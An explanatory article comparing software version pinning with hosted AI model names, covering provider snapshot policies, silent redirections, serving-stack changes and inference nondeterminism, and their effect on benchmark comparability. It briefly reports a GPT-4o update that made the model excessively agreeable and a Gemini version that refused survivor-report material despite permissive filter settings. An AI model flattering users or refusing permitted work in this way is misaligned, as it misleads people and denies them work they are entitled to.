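# Silent model updates and benchmark comparability: how far software version pinning carries over to hosted AI models

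## What version pinning does in software, and what a hosted model name is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers, researchers and regulators use benchmark scores to compare AI models and follow them over time. Many of these models are hosted, meaning they run on a provider's computers and users reach them through an API (application programming interface, a way for one program to call another) without holding the weights, the learned numbers the model computes with. The evaluator publishes a score under a model's name, but the provider decides which system that name refers to. A silent update happens when the provider changes the system but keeps the name and doesn't notify users. Scores from March and September may then describe two different systems under the same name.

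Software engineers have long faced a similar problem. Most programs rely on packages, which are bundles of code that other people wrote and can replace at any time. The standard defence is version pinning, which means requesting one exact version of a package instead of the newest. Pinning works well enough that evaluators of AI models have adopted both the term and the practice. Whether it gives them the same protection depends on what pinning does inside a software project.

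### One package, from request to reinstall

Modelina, an open-source JavaScript library that generates data models, depends on another library called json-schema-ref-parser. *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the files in which the project tracks this dependency. Modelina's developers wrote the version requirement themselves, in a file named `package.json`, as `^11.1.0`. The caret means that 11.1.0 or any newer version is acceptable if its first number is still 11. A looser requirement such as `>=1.4` would set no upper limit.

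A package manager (here npm, the usual one for JavaScript) takes that request to a registry, a public store of packages. It picks a version that satisfies this request and those of every other package in the project, then downloads it. This step, called resolution, turns a name into an actual file. For Modelina, `^11.1.0` resolved to version 11.1.1.

npm then wrote the outcome into a second file, the lockfile. The entry gives the exact version, the web address of the download and a string that begins `sha512-WZyqzPLrWctQ`. That string is a content hash. Anyone can compute it from the bytes of the package, and in practice it comes out different if even one byte changes. The lockfile holds similar entries for the packages that json-schema-ref-parser needs, and for the packages those need, most of which nobody at Modelina ever asked for by name.

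When a new contributor installs the project a year later, npm downloads version 11.1.1, computes the download's hash and compares it with the one in the lockfile. If the two differ, the install fails. Without the lockfile, npm would install the newest release below 12.0.0 available at the time.

The lockfile did three jobs there. It recorded which version the project had used, let npm fetch that version again, and let npm check that the file it received was the same one. People tend to call all of this "pinning", though a lockfile can do some of these jobs without the others. Gamage and colleagues compared the lockfiles of seven package managers and found that all seven record exact versions, but one, Gradle (for Java), leaves out the hashes. A Gradle lockfile therefore records which version to fetch but gives a developer no way to check the file that arrives. Package managers also differ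 in how strictly they enforce the lockfile. Poetry, a package manager for Python, stops with an error if the lockfile disagrees with the versions the developer requested. In the same situation, npm's ordinary install command silently resolves the versions again and overrides the lockfile, so a developer who wants an error has to run `npm ci` instead.

Whether a project stores a lockfile depends largely on its package manager's defaults. Of the 4,859 active open-source projects in the study, 81.4% stored a lockfile alongside their code. The share was 99.7% for Go projects, where the tool creates the file by default, but only three of the 323 Gradle projects had one, because developers must switch the feature on. The study also included interviews with 15 developers. One said that without a hash "you don't know what your dependency is", but none of those who used lockfiles paid attention to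 the hashes, since the package manager compares them. The check requires no effort or judgement from developers, which is a large part of why it gets done.

### Which names hold still

Many packages also use the version number to indicate what kind of change a release makes. They follow a convention called semantic versioning, in which a version has three numbers, major, minor and patch. Under SemVer's *Semantic Versioning 1.0.0*, a bug fix raises the patch number, an addition that leaves existing uses working raises the minor number, and a change that breaks existing uses raises the major number. The caret in Modelina's request therefore allows fixes and additions but stops before the next major version. SemVer's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* also forbids modifying the contents of a version after its release, so even a small change needs a new number.

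Maintainers do not always keep these promises. Almost all the developers whom Gamage and colleagues interviewed had met updates that broke their projects, or version numbers that did not follow the convention. A version number is somebody's statement about the code, whereas a hash is computed from the code itself. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, draw roughly this distinction when they sort the identifiers programmers use by what keeps each one pointing to the same code. The table lists these identifiers from weakest to strongest. It mentions Git, the system most programmers use to keep the history of their code. A commit is one saved state of that history, and a tag is a readable label attached to a commit.

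| Identifier | Example | What keeps it on the same code |
|---|---|---|
| Branch, or the tag "latest" | `main` | Nothing: its purpose is to move |
| Git tag or container tag | `v35` | Custom: whoever controls the project can move it |
| Version number in a registry | `left-pad 0.0.3` | The registry's rule against reusing a number |
| Content hash | `0e58ed8…` | Arithmetic: other content gives another hash |

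Two well-known failures show what goes wrong on the middle rungs.

In March 2016, a package version that other software had pinned disappeared from the npm registry. Azer Koçulu, a programmer in a dispute over the name of a different package, withdrew 273 packages, including left-pad, a tiny utility on which thousands of projects depended, mostly indirectly. npm, the company that ran the registry, reported that installs began failing at a rate of hundreds per minute. Within ten minutes, another developer, Cameron Westland, had published a functionally identical left-pad as version 1.0.0. Installs kept failing because a package deep inside popular tools such as Babel required exactly version 0.0.3, so the strict pin made the outage worse. Service returned after two and a half hours, when npm took the unprecedented step of restoring 0.0.3 from a backup.

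npm changed its rules within days. Under npm's new policy a publisher could no longer withdraw, unaided, a version more than 24 hours old, and nobody could publish different code under a withdrawn name and number. (The company revised the policy again in 2020.) The repair worked because a copy of the file still existed outside its author's control, and because the licence let others republish it.

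In the second failure, the names stayed available but the code behind them changed. GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, runs a service called GitHub Actions that automates tasks such as testing a program after each edit. Projects build these tasks from ready-made steps and usually request each step by its tag. On 14 March 2025 an attacker took over a popular step, tj-actions/changed-files, and moved its tags. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-30066 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the tags from v1 to v45.0.7 were all changed to point at a single malicious commit. Its code printed passwords and access keys into logs, some of which were public. More than 23,000 repositories used the step, according to OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025).

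A project that requested v35 therefore received new code under the old name, even though its own files had not changed, while a project that requested an earlier commit by its full hash still got that commit. *Harden-Runner detection* (Sharma, 2025), the report by the security firm that caught the attack, traces it to a compromised access token belonging to the maintainer's bot account. The firm noticed the substitution because jobs had begun contacting an unexpected network address. It relied on the jobs' behaviour because a tag comes with no hash to compare.

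In August 2025 GitHub (2025) let administrators block any step that a project requests without a full commit hash. It also announced "immutable releases", whose tags nobody can move after publication. In March 2026 attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, a step that runs the security scanner Trivy. The remaining tag was protected as an immutable release, according to GCVE's *GHSA-69FQ-XP46-6X23* (2026).

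The part of the same advisory most relevant to AI models concerns some users who had pinned trivy-action by hash, at a commit from before 9 April 2025. They received the code they had asked for, but that code fetched a helper, setup-trivy, without pinning it, and the helper was malicious for about four hours. A hash covers only the code it was computed from, not other code fetched when that code runs.

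Nix, a package manager designed to pin everything a build depends on, stores each package at a path containing a hash that depends on the exact versions of all its dependencies and on the build settings. If two paths match, so do the environments that produced the packages. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2024), in *Reproducibility of Build Environments through Space and Time*, took 200 revisions of the Nix package collection from 2017 to 2023 and recomputed the paths for 7,010,516 packages on a different operating system and with a different version of Nix. Of these paths, 99.99% matched those that Nix's own build servers had listed at the time. The few exceptions came from recipes written to depend on something external, such as the version of Nix in use.

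That figure concerns the recipes, not finished programs. Malka and colleagues also ran the builds, but only for the oldest revision. Of the 14,461 packages that had built successfully in 2017, 14,452 did so again about six years later. Three of the nine failures came from build scripts that rejected the newer system, and another came from a test that relied on a certificate that had since expired. The team did not check whether the rebuilt programs matched the originals byte for byte. Nix's cache still supplied the old source code, so the result depended, like the rescue of left-pad, on somebody having kept the files.

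### What answers to a model name

From the user's side, calling a hosted model looks much like requesting a package. A program sends the provider a model name, a prompt and settings such as temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. The provider's servers work out which model the name currently refers to, run it on the prompt and send back text. A developer who downloads a package from npm can hash it, store it and run it again in ten years. A user of a hosted model can't do this, because the provider sends only the output and keeps the model on its own servers.

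The name in the message may be an alias, which the provider can point at a newer version, or it may identify a snapshot, a version the provider says it will keep fixed. For example, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o had the alias `gpt-4o`, which in the spring of 2026 pointed to the snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. Providers differ in how they form these names and what they promise about them, but an alias belongs at the bottom of the table above, with branches and "latest".

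A snapshot name is closer to a Git tag, which its owner intends to leave alone but could move, than to a version number in a package registry. Evaluators commonly treat it as the latter, which it resembles because it includes a date. npm's rule against reusing a version number is effective because the registry and the publisher are different parties, and because thousands of users hold copies and hashes that would expose a breach. For a hosted model, the publisher and the registry are often the same company, and nobody outside it has a copy. Most providers have good reason to keep their word, but users would struggle to detect it if one did not.

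A model's answers depend on more than its weights. Ristea and Mavroudis also list the system prompts (standing instructions that the provider or customer places ahead of the user's text), any document search, the filters that screen for misuse, the settings for generating text, the serving software and the hardware. These other parts make up the serving stack, and providers change them on their own schedules for ordinary reasons such as capacity, cost and safety. A provider could therefore keep a snapshot's weights unchanged for years and still change the answers. Similarly, users of trivy-action who had pinned a commit still got a helper that they had not pinned.

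Semantic versioning offers little help here because it is defined in terms of a package's declared public interface, which lists what the package accepts and returns. For a hosted model, that interface is the format of the request and the reply. The answers, which are what a benchmark measures, can all change while the format stays compatible.

### When two scores are comparable

Suppose an evaluator scores model A at 71% in March and model B at 74% in September, and concludes that B is better. That conclusion depends on both runs using the same questions, prompts, settings and scoring method, and on the gap being larger than the chance variation between runs. Evaluators control most of these conditions. The conclusion also depends on the name "A" still referring in September to the model tested in March, which evaluators do not control. If the name now refers to a different model, the evaluator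 has ranked B above a model that nobody can use any more, and the scores are weaker evidence for a reader choosing between the two names today.

The same difficulty arises when a team repeats a measurement on a single model. Suppose a second team queries the same model name and gets a different result. If the name still refers to the same system, either the first result was wrong or the two teams worked differently, and scientists have ordinary ways to resolve both. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that when the name is unreliable, the system itself may also have changed, and the second team cannot tell which explanation is correct.

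They give the missing condition an exact form. Let *I* be the set of identifiers, such as model names, and *S* the set of possible configurations. A resolution *r* assigns to each identifier *i* either a configuration in *S* or the symbol ⊥, which stands for "nothing found". Let *C* be a context, meaning a set of observations: all calls in a given year, say, or all calls from one country or one class of customer. Write *r*(*i*; *c*) for what the identifier delivers at observation *c*. Then

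stable(*r*, *i*, *C*) holds if there is one *s* in *S* ∪ {⊥} such that *r*(*i*; *c*) = *s* for every *c* in *C*.

A name is stable over a context *C* if it resolves to the same configuration at every observation in *C*. Stability therefore depends on the context. An alias may be stable over an afternoon but not over a year, and a snapshot might be stable for customers in one region but not across two. The relevant context is the one in which people intend to use the score. For a leaderboard that compares this spring's models with last spring's, *C* must cover at least that year.

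Because the definition allows ⊥ as a result, a name that fails to resolve every time counts as stable, as `left-pad 0.0.3` would have if npm had never restored it. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore call a claim "bound" only if its identifier is stable over the relevant context and also resolves to something. Any other claim is "unbound". An unbound claim may be true of the system the evaluator tested, but later readers have no procedure for getting from the name back to that system.

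The definition is easy to apply to software, because comparing hashes shows whether two downloads are the same *s*. It is harder to apply to hosted models, for two reasons. The first is that Ristea and Mavroudis call a name unstable when it resolves to "materially different" configurations, so someone has to decide which differences are material. A one-byte change to a package alters its hash whether or not the byte matters. A provider that moves a model to newer chips has changed the configuration, which may or may not affect scores.

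The other problem is that the user never sees *s*. Outsiders have only the outputs, the documentation and whatever details the provider attaches to a reply. Those details can confuse as much as they help. For example, OpenAI attached a label to each answer to identify the system behind it, but the label kept changing even under dated snapshots. npm can check in a fraction of a second whether a package matches the pinned version by comparing hashes. Users of a hosted model have no artefact to hash, so finding out whether the model has changed takes research.

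An evaluator can try to pin a hosted model by recording its snapshot name, requesting that name again the next year and looking for signs of change. These steps match the three functions of a lockfile, which are to record a version, fetch it and check it. In software, all three rely on a file that the user can hold. With a hosted model, the provider keeps the artefact, so some of these steps may not work as they do in software.

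## Choosing which model name to test

An evaluator can often request the same hosted model under more than one name. While `gpt-4o` pointed to `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, a test under either name measured the same version, but only the longer name lets a later reader work out which version was tested.

Evaluators can't tell aliases from snapshots by name alone. They have to look up each provider's naming rules, which differ and sometimes change.

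### What the providers promise

Anthropic has the strictest written rule. Its *Model IDs and versioning* commits the company to keeping the model behind an ID constant for as long as the ID exists, and to releasing any updated version under a new ID. Before the Claude 4.6 generation, these IDs ended in a date, as in `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. The same models also had shorter names, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5`, which were aliases for the newest dated snapshot of that version. Anthropic dropped the dates with the 4.6 generation, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot, even though it looks like the older aliases. Anthropic says it is a common misconception that the newer short names point to the latest version. The commitment covers the model but not the serving stack around it, which can still change.

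In OpenAI's older naming scheme, a name with a date was a snapshot, and the same name without the date was an alias for one of the snapshots. Its recent models break this pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for a model released in September 2026, explains that snapshots let customers "lock in a specific version of the model" so that its behaviour stays consistent, but lists only one snapshot, the undated `gpt-6-astra`. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* also lists a single undated snapshot, `gpt-5.6-sol`. Its alias is the shorter `gpt-5.6`, which routes requests to `gpt-5.6-sol`, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*.

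OpenAI doesn't state as plainly as Anthropic does that each undated name will always refer to the same model, but it treats those names as fixed. For example, OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue* describes an alias for approved cybersecurity users and gives `gpt-5.6-sol` as the snapshot behind it. And when OpenAI had a successor to `gpt-6-sol` ready only a week after releasing that model, it gave the successor a new name, `gpt-6.1-sol`.

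OpenAI intends its "latest" names to point to different models over time. Its *Changelog* records that the company introduced `chat-latest`, an alias for a model then in use in ChatGPT, in May 2026 and updated it in June, August and October. OpenAI calls `chat-latest` a "snapshot" in these entries but promises regular updates to the "underlying model snapshot" in the same paragraph, so a name labelled a snapshot can still change models. OpenAI's *Models* catalogue, as of August 2026, uses the word "alias" for only two of its dozens of entries, and `gpt-4o` is not one of them, although it had moved between snapshots.

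It is less clear how much a snapshot guarantees. In 2023, OpenAI employee Logan Kilpatrick said that the API's models were "static", as the programmer Willison (2023) recorded on a blog. Two years later Ted Sanders, a research manager at the company, said that OpenAI never silently changed models in the API and would give a changed model a new name, though he made an explicit exception for `chatgpt-4o-latest` (quoted in Willison 2025). The company's current documentation is more guarded, offering fixed versions but not promising unchanged answers. *API Overview* describes outputs as variable by nature and recommends that customers who want consistency use pinned versions and also run their own evaluations.

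OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later it fixed a bug in how both models encoded images that had made them worse at understanding images. It kept the same model names and advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. An evaluator who tested GPT-6 Sol on a visual benchmark on 23 September and again on 26 September could have got two different scores under one name. OpenAI announced the fix, so the update was not silent, but it announced no separate name for the earlier behaviour.

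Google's promise is looser. It sorts its Gemini model names into stable, preview, latest and experimental. A stable name such as `gemini-3.6-flash` points to one specific model. Google says stable models "usually don't change" but doesn't describe the exceptions. A "latest" name such as `gemini-flash-latest` switches to each new release of that type of model. In July 2026 Google promised two weeks' notice by email before any such switch, but by October it had narrowed the promise to "breaking changes".

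Google's list of models does not define that term. If Google uses it the way software developers do, it could switch `gemini-flash-latest` to a new model without notice, as long as the format of requests and replies stayed the same. A provider can also rewrite its naming rules at the same web address, so an evaluator who relies on a rule should keep a dated copy of it.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, has no comparable snapshot system in its API. It changes the models behind names that look specific. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log*, the company put a new version behind `deepseek-v4-flash` on 31 July 2026 and another behind `deepseek-v4-pro` on 13 August. On 17 October it replaced the model behind `deepseek-flash` with one it calls DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of hard questions from many disciplines, DeepSeek reported 36.8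 for the September version of `deepseek-flash` without tools and 42.6 for the October version.

The table applies these rules to some of the names an evaluator might consider.

| Name in the request | Provider | Can the model behind it change? |
|---|---|---|
| `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` | Anthropic | No: dated snapshot |
| `claude-sonnet-4-5` | Anthropic | Yes: alias for the newest 4.5 snapshot |
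| `claude-sonnet-4-6` | Anthropic | No: undated snapshot |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | OpenAI | No: dated snapshot |
| `gpt-4o` | OpenAI | Yes: alias, which has already moved |
| `gpt-6-astra` | OpenAI | No: the only snapshot listed, undated |
| `chat-latest` | OpenAI | Yes: updated every month or two |
| `gemini-3.6-flash` | Google | Not "usually" |
| `gemini-flash-latest` | Google | Yes: moves with each release |
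| `deepseek-v4-pro`, `deepseek-flash` | DeepSeek | Yes: both have already changed |

Knowing that a name is an alias isn't enough to work out which model it pointed to on a given day. In a 2025 thread on OpenAI's forum, *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a developer asked when `gpt-4o` had started pointing to its August 2024 snapshot. Another user replied with a home-made list of 25 aliases and their current targets. When the developer asked again for the date, the reply was an estimate from memory of about a month after the snapshot's release. That estimate is too imprecise to settle which of two models produced a score published under `gpt-4o` in late summer 2024. The user who posted the list also pointed out that most of the aliases had only ever had one possible target, so many scores published under an alias are less ambiguous than they look.

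### When a specific name delivered another model

In the spring of 2025 Google offered a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro under the name `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`. In early May it released a newer preview, whose name ended in `05-06`, and requests for the older name began to return the newer model. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a paying customer showed that they had requested the March version but the reply's `modelVersion` field gave the May one. The answers had been cut short for a week, and the customer had spent hours looking for the mistake in their own code.

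Other developers complained that Google had made the switch without notice. Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* reported that one of them objected that existing workflows, prompts and evaluations were no longer reliable because they were now using a different model. Techzine also described the case of Jack Darcy, an Australian developer whose software helps survivors of sexual violence turn their accounts into structured reports for legal purposes. After the May release, the model refused such material even where Darcy had set the safety filters to allow it, and some users got stuck during intake interviews.

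Google formally replied eight days after the complaint, according to an update in the thread's title. In a later post, a developer who liked the model's next version wrote that Google still hadn't clarified what its model names meant or whether anyone could rely on them.

Google had labelled the March model a preview, so developers could expect it to be short-lived. Their stronger complaint was that the old name kept working. If Google had returned an error for it, the customer with the truncated answers would have known immediately that the March model was gone.

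DeepSeek planned a similar redirection in September 2026 but told its users first. According to *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company announced on 9 September that it would send all V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, until it released V4.1 Pro. The next day it released V4.1 Flash and postponed the switch to noon Beijing time on 14 September. In an email to API users, posted to a discussion site by lionkor as *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)* (2026), DeepSeek argued that Flash had surpassed Pro in performance, cost, speed and completion time.

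On 11 September DeepSeek reversed the decision, citing user demand, and said it would continue to serve V4 Pro after the 14th on the same billing terms. The reversal did not cover `deepseek-v4-flash`. DeepSeek had already retired that model and was sending requests for it to V4.1 Flash, an arrangement which it described as temporary.

DeepSeek recorded the reversal in its change log, but by late November it had not corrected its original release notice, in which it announced that all `deepseek-v4-pro` requests would go to V4.1 Flash from 14 September (DeepSeek, 2026). An evaluator who found only the notice would wrongly attribute every V4 Pro score after that date to V4.1 Flash.

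The reversal also preserved less than the unchanged name might lead users to expect. Those who tested `deepseek-v4-pro` in June were testing a preview, which DeepSeek replaced under the same name in August. In *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, Willison (2026) found the new version already available through the API on 12 August and could see no obvious announcement from the company. DeepSeek's own entry is dated 13 August. Given the time difference, the gap may have been only hours, but evaluators had no notice to consult during that time.

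Advance notice lets an evaluator prepare for a redirection. DeepSeek's plan would have given evaluators five days to finish their V4 Pro runs and test both models on the same questions, and they could have labelled any later scores correctly. Without notice, an evaluator may publish a score under the wrong name and never find out. In the Gemini redirection, a field in the replies identified the newer model, but only people who checked that field could notice the change. With or without notice, nobody can go back to the old model after the redirection.

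Redirecting a model name has some advantages. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026), a commentary written before the reversal, concedes that sending requests to another model is gentler than letting them fail, and that the replacement's output cost about a third as much. It also reports developers' objections. One didn't want to start testing Flash in production after validating a workflow on Pro. Another, who ran education software, had to repeat a content-safety review whenever the underlying model changed.

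An evaluator is usually better off if a model name returns an error than if it returns another model's answers, though a working product is often better off with the other model's answers. An error, like the one for `left-pad 0.0.3` in 2016, stops the evaluation, so nobody publishes a score. If another model answers instead, the evaluation finishes normally and produces a score under the wrong model's name.

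### What pinning costs, and who pays

Software developers have long argued over whether to pin their packages, because a pinned package doesn't receive fixes. He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, measured this drawback in npm. They sampled 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other GitHub projects that used npm. For each one, they made a second version of the file listing its dependencies, without the symbols that let direct dependencies move to newer releases. They resolved the dependencies in both versions at five points between September 2022 and September 2023, using an undocumented npm option that installs packages as if on an earlier date.

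The pinned projects had an average of 2.70 dependencies with known security flaws, compared with 2.13 for the originals. They also had more outdated direct dependencies, averaging 8.78 compared with 5.96. These figures assume that developers made no manual changes for a year, which makes pinning look worse than it would in a well-maintained project. Projects also varied widely, and the median project had no vulnerable dependencies, whether pinned or not.

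The paper's title refers to a different result, which is that pinning direct dependencies barely helped keep out malicious updates. Many developers pin for this purpose, to avoid attacks such as the one that hit tj-actions. He and colleagues found that pinning only reduced the number of version requirements that allowed automatic updates from 432 to 428 in the average project, because nearly all of them belonged to indirect dependencies. In projects with about 500 or more dependencies, pinning could even increase the exposure because of how npm resolves versions. A lockfile closes this gap for an application, but a library cannot pass its lockfile on to the projects that use it.

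Both results carry over to hosted models, but in different ways. The weak protection of pinning carries over directly, because a snapshot name does not pin the serving stack.

A developer who leaves an old package in a product exposes its users to flaws already fixed in newer versions. An evaluator who tests an old model snapshot doesn't expose anyone to those flaws, but the score may describe a model that fewer and fewer people use. The evaluator may report a weakness that the provider has since repaired, or miss one that a newer version introduced.

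The best argument for testing an alias is that developers who write `gpt-5.6` or `gemini-flash-latest` into their programs get whichever model the name currently points to, and so do their customers. If a regulator wants to know how a service treats the public this month, that model is the right one to test. Sometimes an alias is the only option. In a *Feature Request* on OpenAI's forum, a user asked the company for a dated version of `gpt-5-chat-latest`, the GPT-5 model used in ChatGPT, so that open research on it could be reproducible. Even a score for that alias describes ChatGPT only approximately, since the app adds its own instructions and tools.

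Testing a snapshot makes results easier to repeat, because two teams whose results differ can check their own methods before they suspect the model. It also makes changes in score easier to explain. Suppose an evaluator rewrites the prompt in June and the score rises from 70% to 75%. If the evaluator used an alias that switched to a new model that month, the gain could have come from the new prompt, the new model or both. With a snapshot, the evaluator can attribute most of the gain to the prompt, provided that it is larger than chance variation. Snapshots are also necessary for showing that an update made a model worse, because the old and new versions must be tested side by side.

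On balance, a snapshot is the better default for a benchmark. The drawbacks of pinning that He and colleagues measured build up because a pinned package stays in use while other software changes, whereas a benchmark run ends within hours or days. Requesting the longer name costs the evaluator nothing extra at the time. The exception is a leaderboard that runs for years, whose maintainers must pay to test each new snapshot and add it as a separate entry. Testing an alias and keeping a single row would save them money, but readers could no longer tell which model the row refers to.

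The software trade-off between repeatability and receiving fixes is also weaker for hosted models in one respect. GPT-6 Sol's image repair reached people who had requested the model by its exact name, so using the exact name didn't fully protect repeatability.

### Matching the name to the claim

An evaluator should choose which model name to request based on the claim they intend to publish. In Ristea and Mavroudis's terms, the name has to be stable over every occasion that claim covers.

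If a claim is about a model, the evaluator should request a snapshot and publish its full name. For example, the claim "Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5" requires testing `claude-sonnet-4-6` and `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. The shorter name `claude-sonnet-4-5` is not sufficient, even though it would usually resolve to the same snapshot.

To report what a service gives its users, the evaluator should test the alias those users request and include the test dates in the claim. "`gemini-flash-latest` answered 80% of these questions correctly between 3 and 5 October" stays true after Google points the alias to another model, but "Gemini Flash answers 80% of these questions correctly" may not. To claim that the service has improved since spring, the evaluator needs results from the alias in spring and again now. To attribute the improvement to a new model, the evaluator also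 needs to test the snapshots behind the alias under the same conditions.

Some providers offer no snapshot of the model being tested, which limits what a score can show. A `deepseek-flash` score from September supports a claim only about what DeepSeek's API delivered that month. An evaluator who wants to make a lasting claim about the model can test its published weights instead. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model with a popular open-source program, lists the launch and October versions as separate downloads, `DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash` and `DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017`. A result from the first download is evidence about that version wherever it runs, but only indirect evidence about what DeepSeek's servers returned under `deepseek-flash`.

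## What can still change under a fixed model name

An evaluator who asks `claude-sonnet-4-6` the same 500 questions in March and again in September is testing the same weights, because Anthropic treats that ID as a fixed snapshot. But the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic may have changed in between, and Anthropic warns that such changes occasionally produce "minor differences in observable behavior". If customers notice a difference under a stable ID, Anthropic says the most likely cause is an infrastructure update.

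A change that no customer would notice in conversation can still matter to an evaluator, because it may shift a model's benchmark score by more than the gap between two models on a leaderboard.

### One request through the serving stack

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what providers disclose about changes after release. They covered nine companies that serve their own models and seven hosts that serve other companies' models, using only public documents and ordinary API access, which is all most outside evaluators have. The table is ordered by a simplified version of the path a request takes through the stack.

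| Layer | What can change under the same name | What an API user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Router | Which servers, chips or region handle the request | Nothing |
| Hidden instructions | Text the provider adds to the user's prompt | Usually nothing |
| Safety filters | Which requests the provider blocks or sends elsewhere | A refusal or another model's name, if the provider reports it |
| Weights | Under an alias, the model itself; at some hosts, its numerical precision | The model name, on the provider's word |
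| Inference software and hardware | The order and precision of the arithmetic | Usually nothing |
| Sampling and defaults | How the system picks each word; how long the model reasons | The settings the user sent, but not how the provider applies them |

A provider runs many copies of a model, and a router assigns each request to one of them. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that providers also use different configurations for trials, staged releases, regions and account types. Two evaluators could therefore test different systems under one name at the same time. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider whose replies showed which copy had handled a request. Routing affects scores only if the copies behave differently.

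A short hidden instruction can lower a model's evaluation scores. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, to limit the length of its messages. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt one by one to measure their effects, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop with the length limit for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the line on 20 April, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

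According to the same postmortem, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code requested from "high" to "medium" on 4 March, because users had complained of long waits, and restored it on 7 April. A message in the program explained the change, but anyone who benchmarked Claude Code during those five weeks without setting the level themselves tested a weaker configuration. A bug introduced on 26 March and fixed on 10 April also made the agent keep discarding its earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour.

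None of these changes affected the API, so evaluators who called the models from their own code could ignore them. Those who tested Claude Code could at least record its version, since it is a program that users install. Anthropic says version 2.1.116 resolved all three problems. Evaluators have no such version number for most layers on the provider's side.

Safety filters matter most for benchmarks with questions that look dangerous. A stricter filter lowers scores on benchmarks that reward correct answers and raises them on benchmarks that reward refusals. Abraham and Bucknall report that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. GPT-5 may therefore refuse a question on one service that it answers on the other.

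Even the weights can vary under one name. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model excessively agreeable, and reversed it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis note that users saw the label "GPT-4o" throughout. A snapshot name should prevent that, but a host may also quantize an open model, which means storing its weights in fewer bits to save memory, and the rounding can change answers. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the precision it used. It served OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the MXFP4 format, while Groq did not disclose its format for the same model.

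### Why identical requests get different answers

A changed answer does not prove that any of these layers has changed. The same prompt often produces different text on an unchanged server, even at a temperature of 0. That setting should make the output repeatable, because the system always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word).

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, written by Horace He in September 2025, traces most of this variation to how busy the server is. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. With room for only three, 1230 + 23.4 comes out as 1250 instead of 1253.4. The order of a sum therefore affects the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic,

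(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

A language model computes an enormous number of sums for each token. To save time, the server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on traffic. The software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes to use the chip fully, so the same request can produce slightly different numbers depending on how many other people are using the service. The same token usually still ranks first. But when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the text may then change too because each token depends on those before it.

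An unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently because the server processes the prompt in a batch with other requests, and the user has no control over what else is in the batch. "Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference" shows that batching is the main cause, not parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, which programmers often blame. Given exactly the same batch, the server repeats its results exactly.

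Thinking Machines gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

The team then rewrote the parts of the software that add up numbers so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This slowed the server. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some improvement. SGLang is another widely used program for serving models. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from LMSYS, the group behind SGLang, also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of the problem.

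Two different sentences about Feynman's birthplace could both be marked correct, so a change in wording doesn't necessarily change a score. But scores can change too, especially for models that reason at length before answering. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025) reports tests of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, with different numbers and types of GPU and different batch sizes. Accuracy varied by up to 9% and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens, even though the model always picked the most probable token.

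That 9% combines two kinds of variation. Batch size changes from minute to minute on its own, while moving a model to another type of chip is a decision by the provider. To an outside evaluator, both appear only as slightly different answers. Before attributing a change in score to an update, the evaluator therefore needs to know how much the score varies between runs close together in time.

### Serving faults in August 2025

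In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving stack made several Claude models perform worse while their IDs stayed the same. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes the faults in unusual detail.

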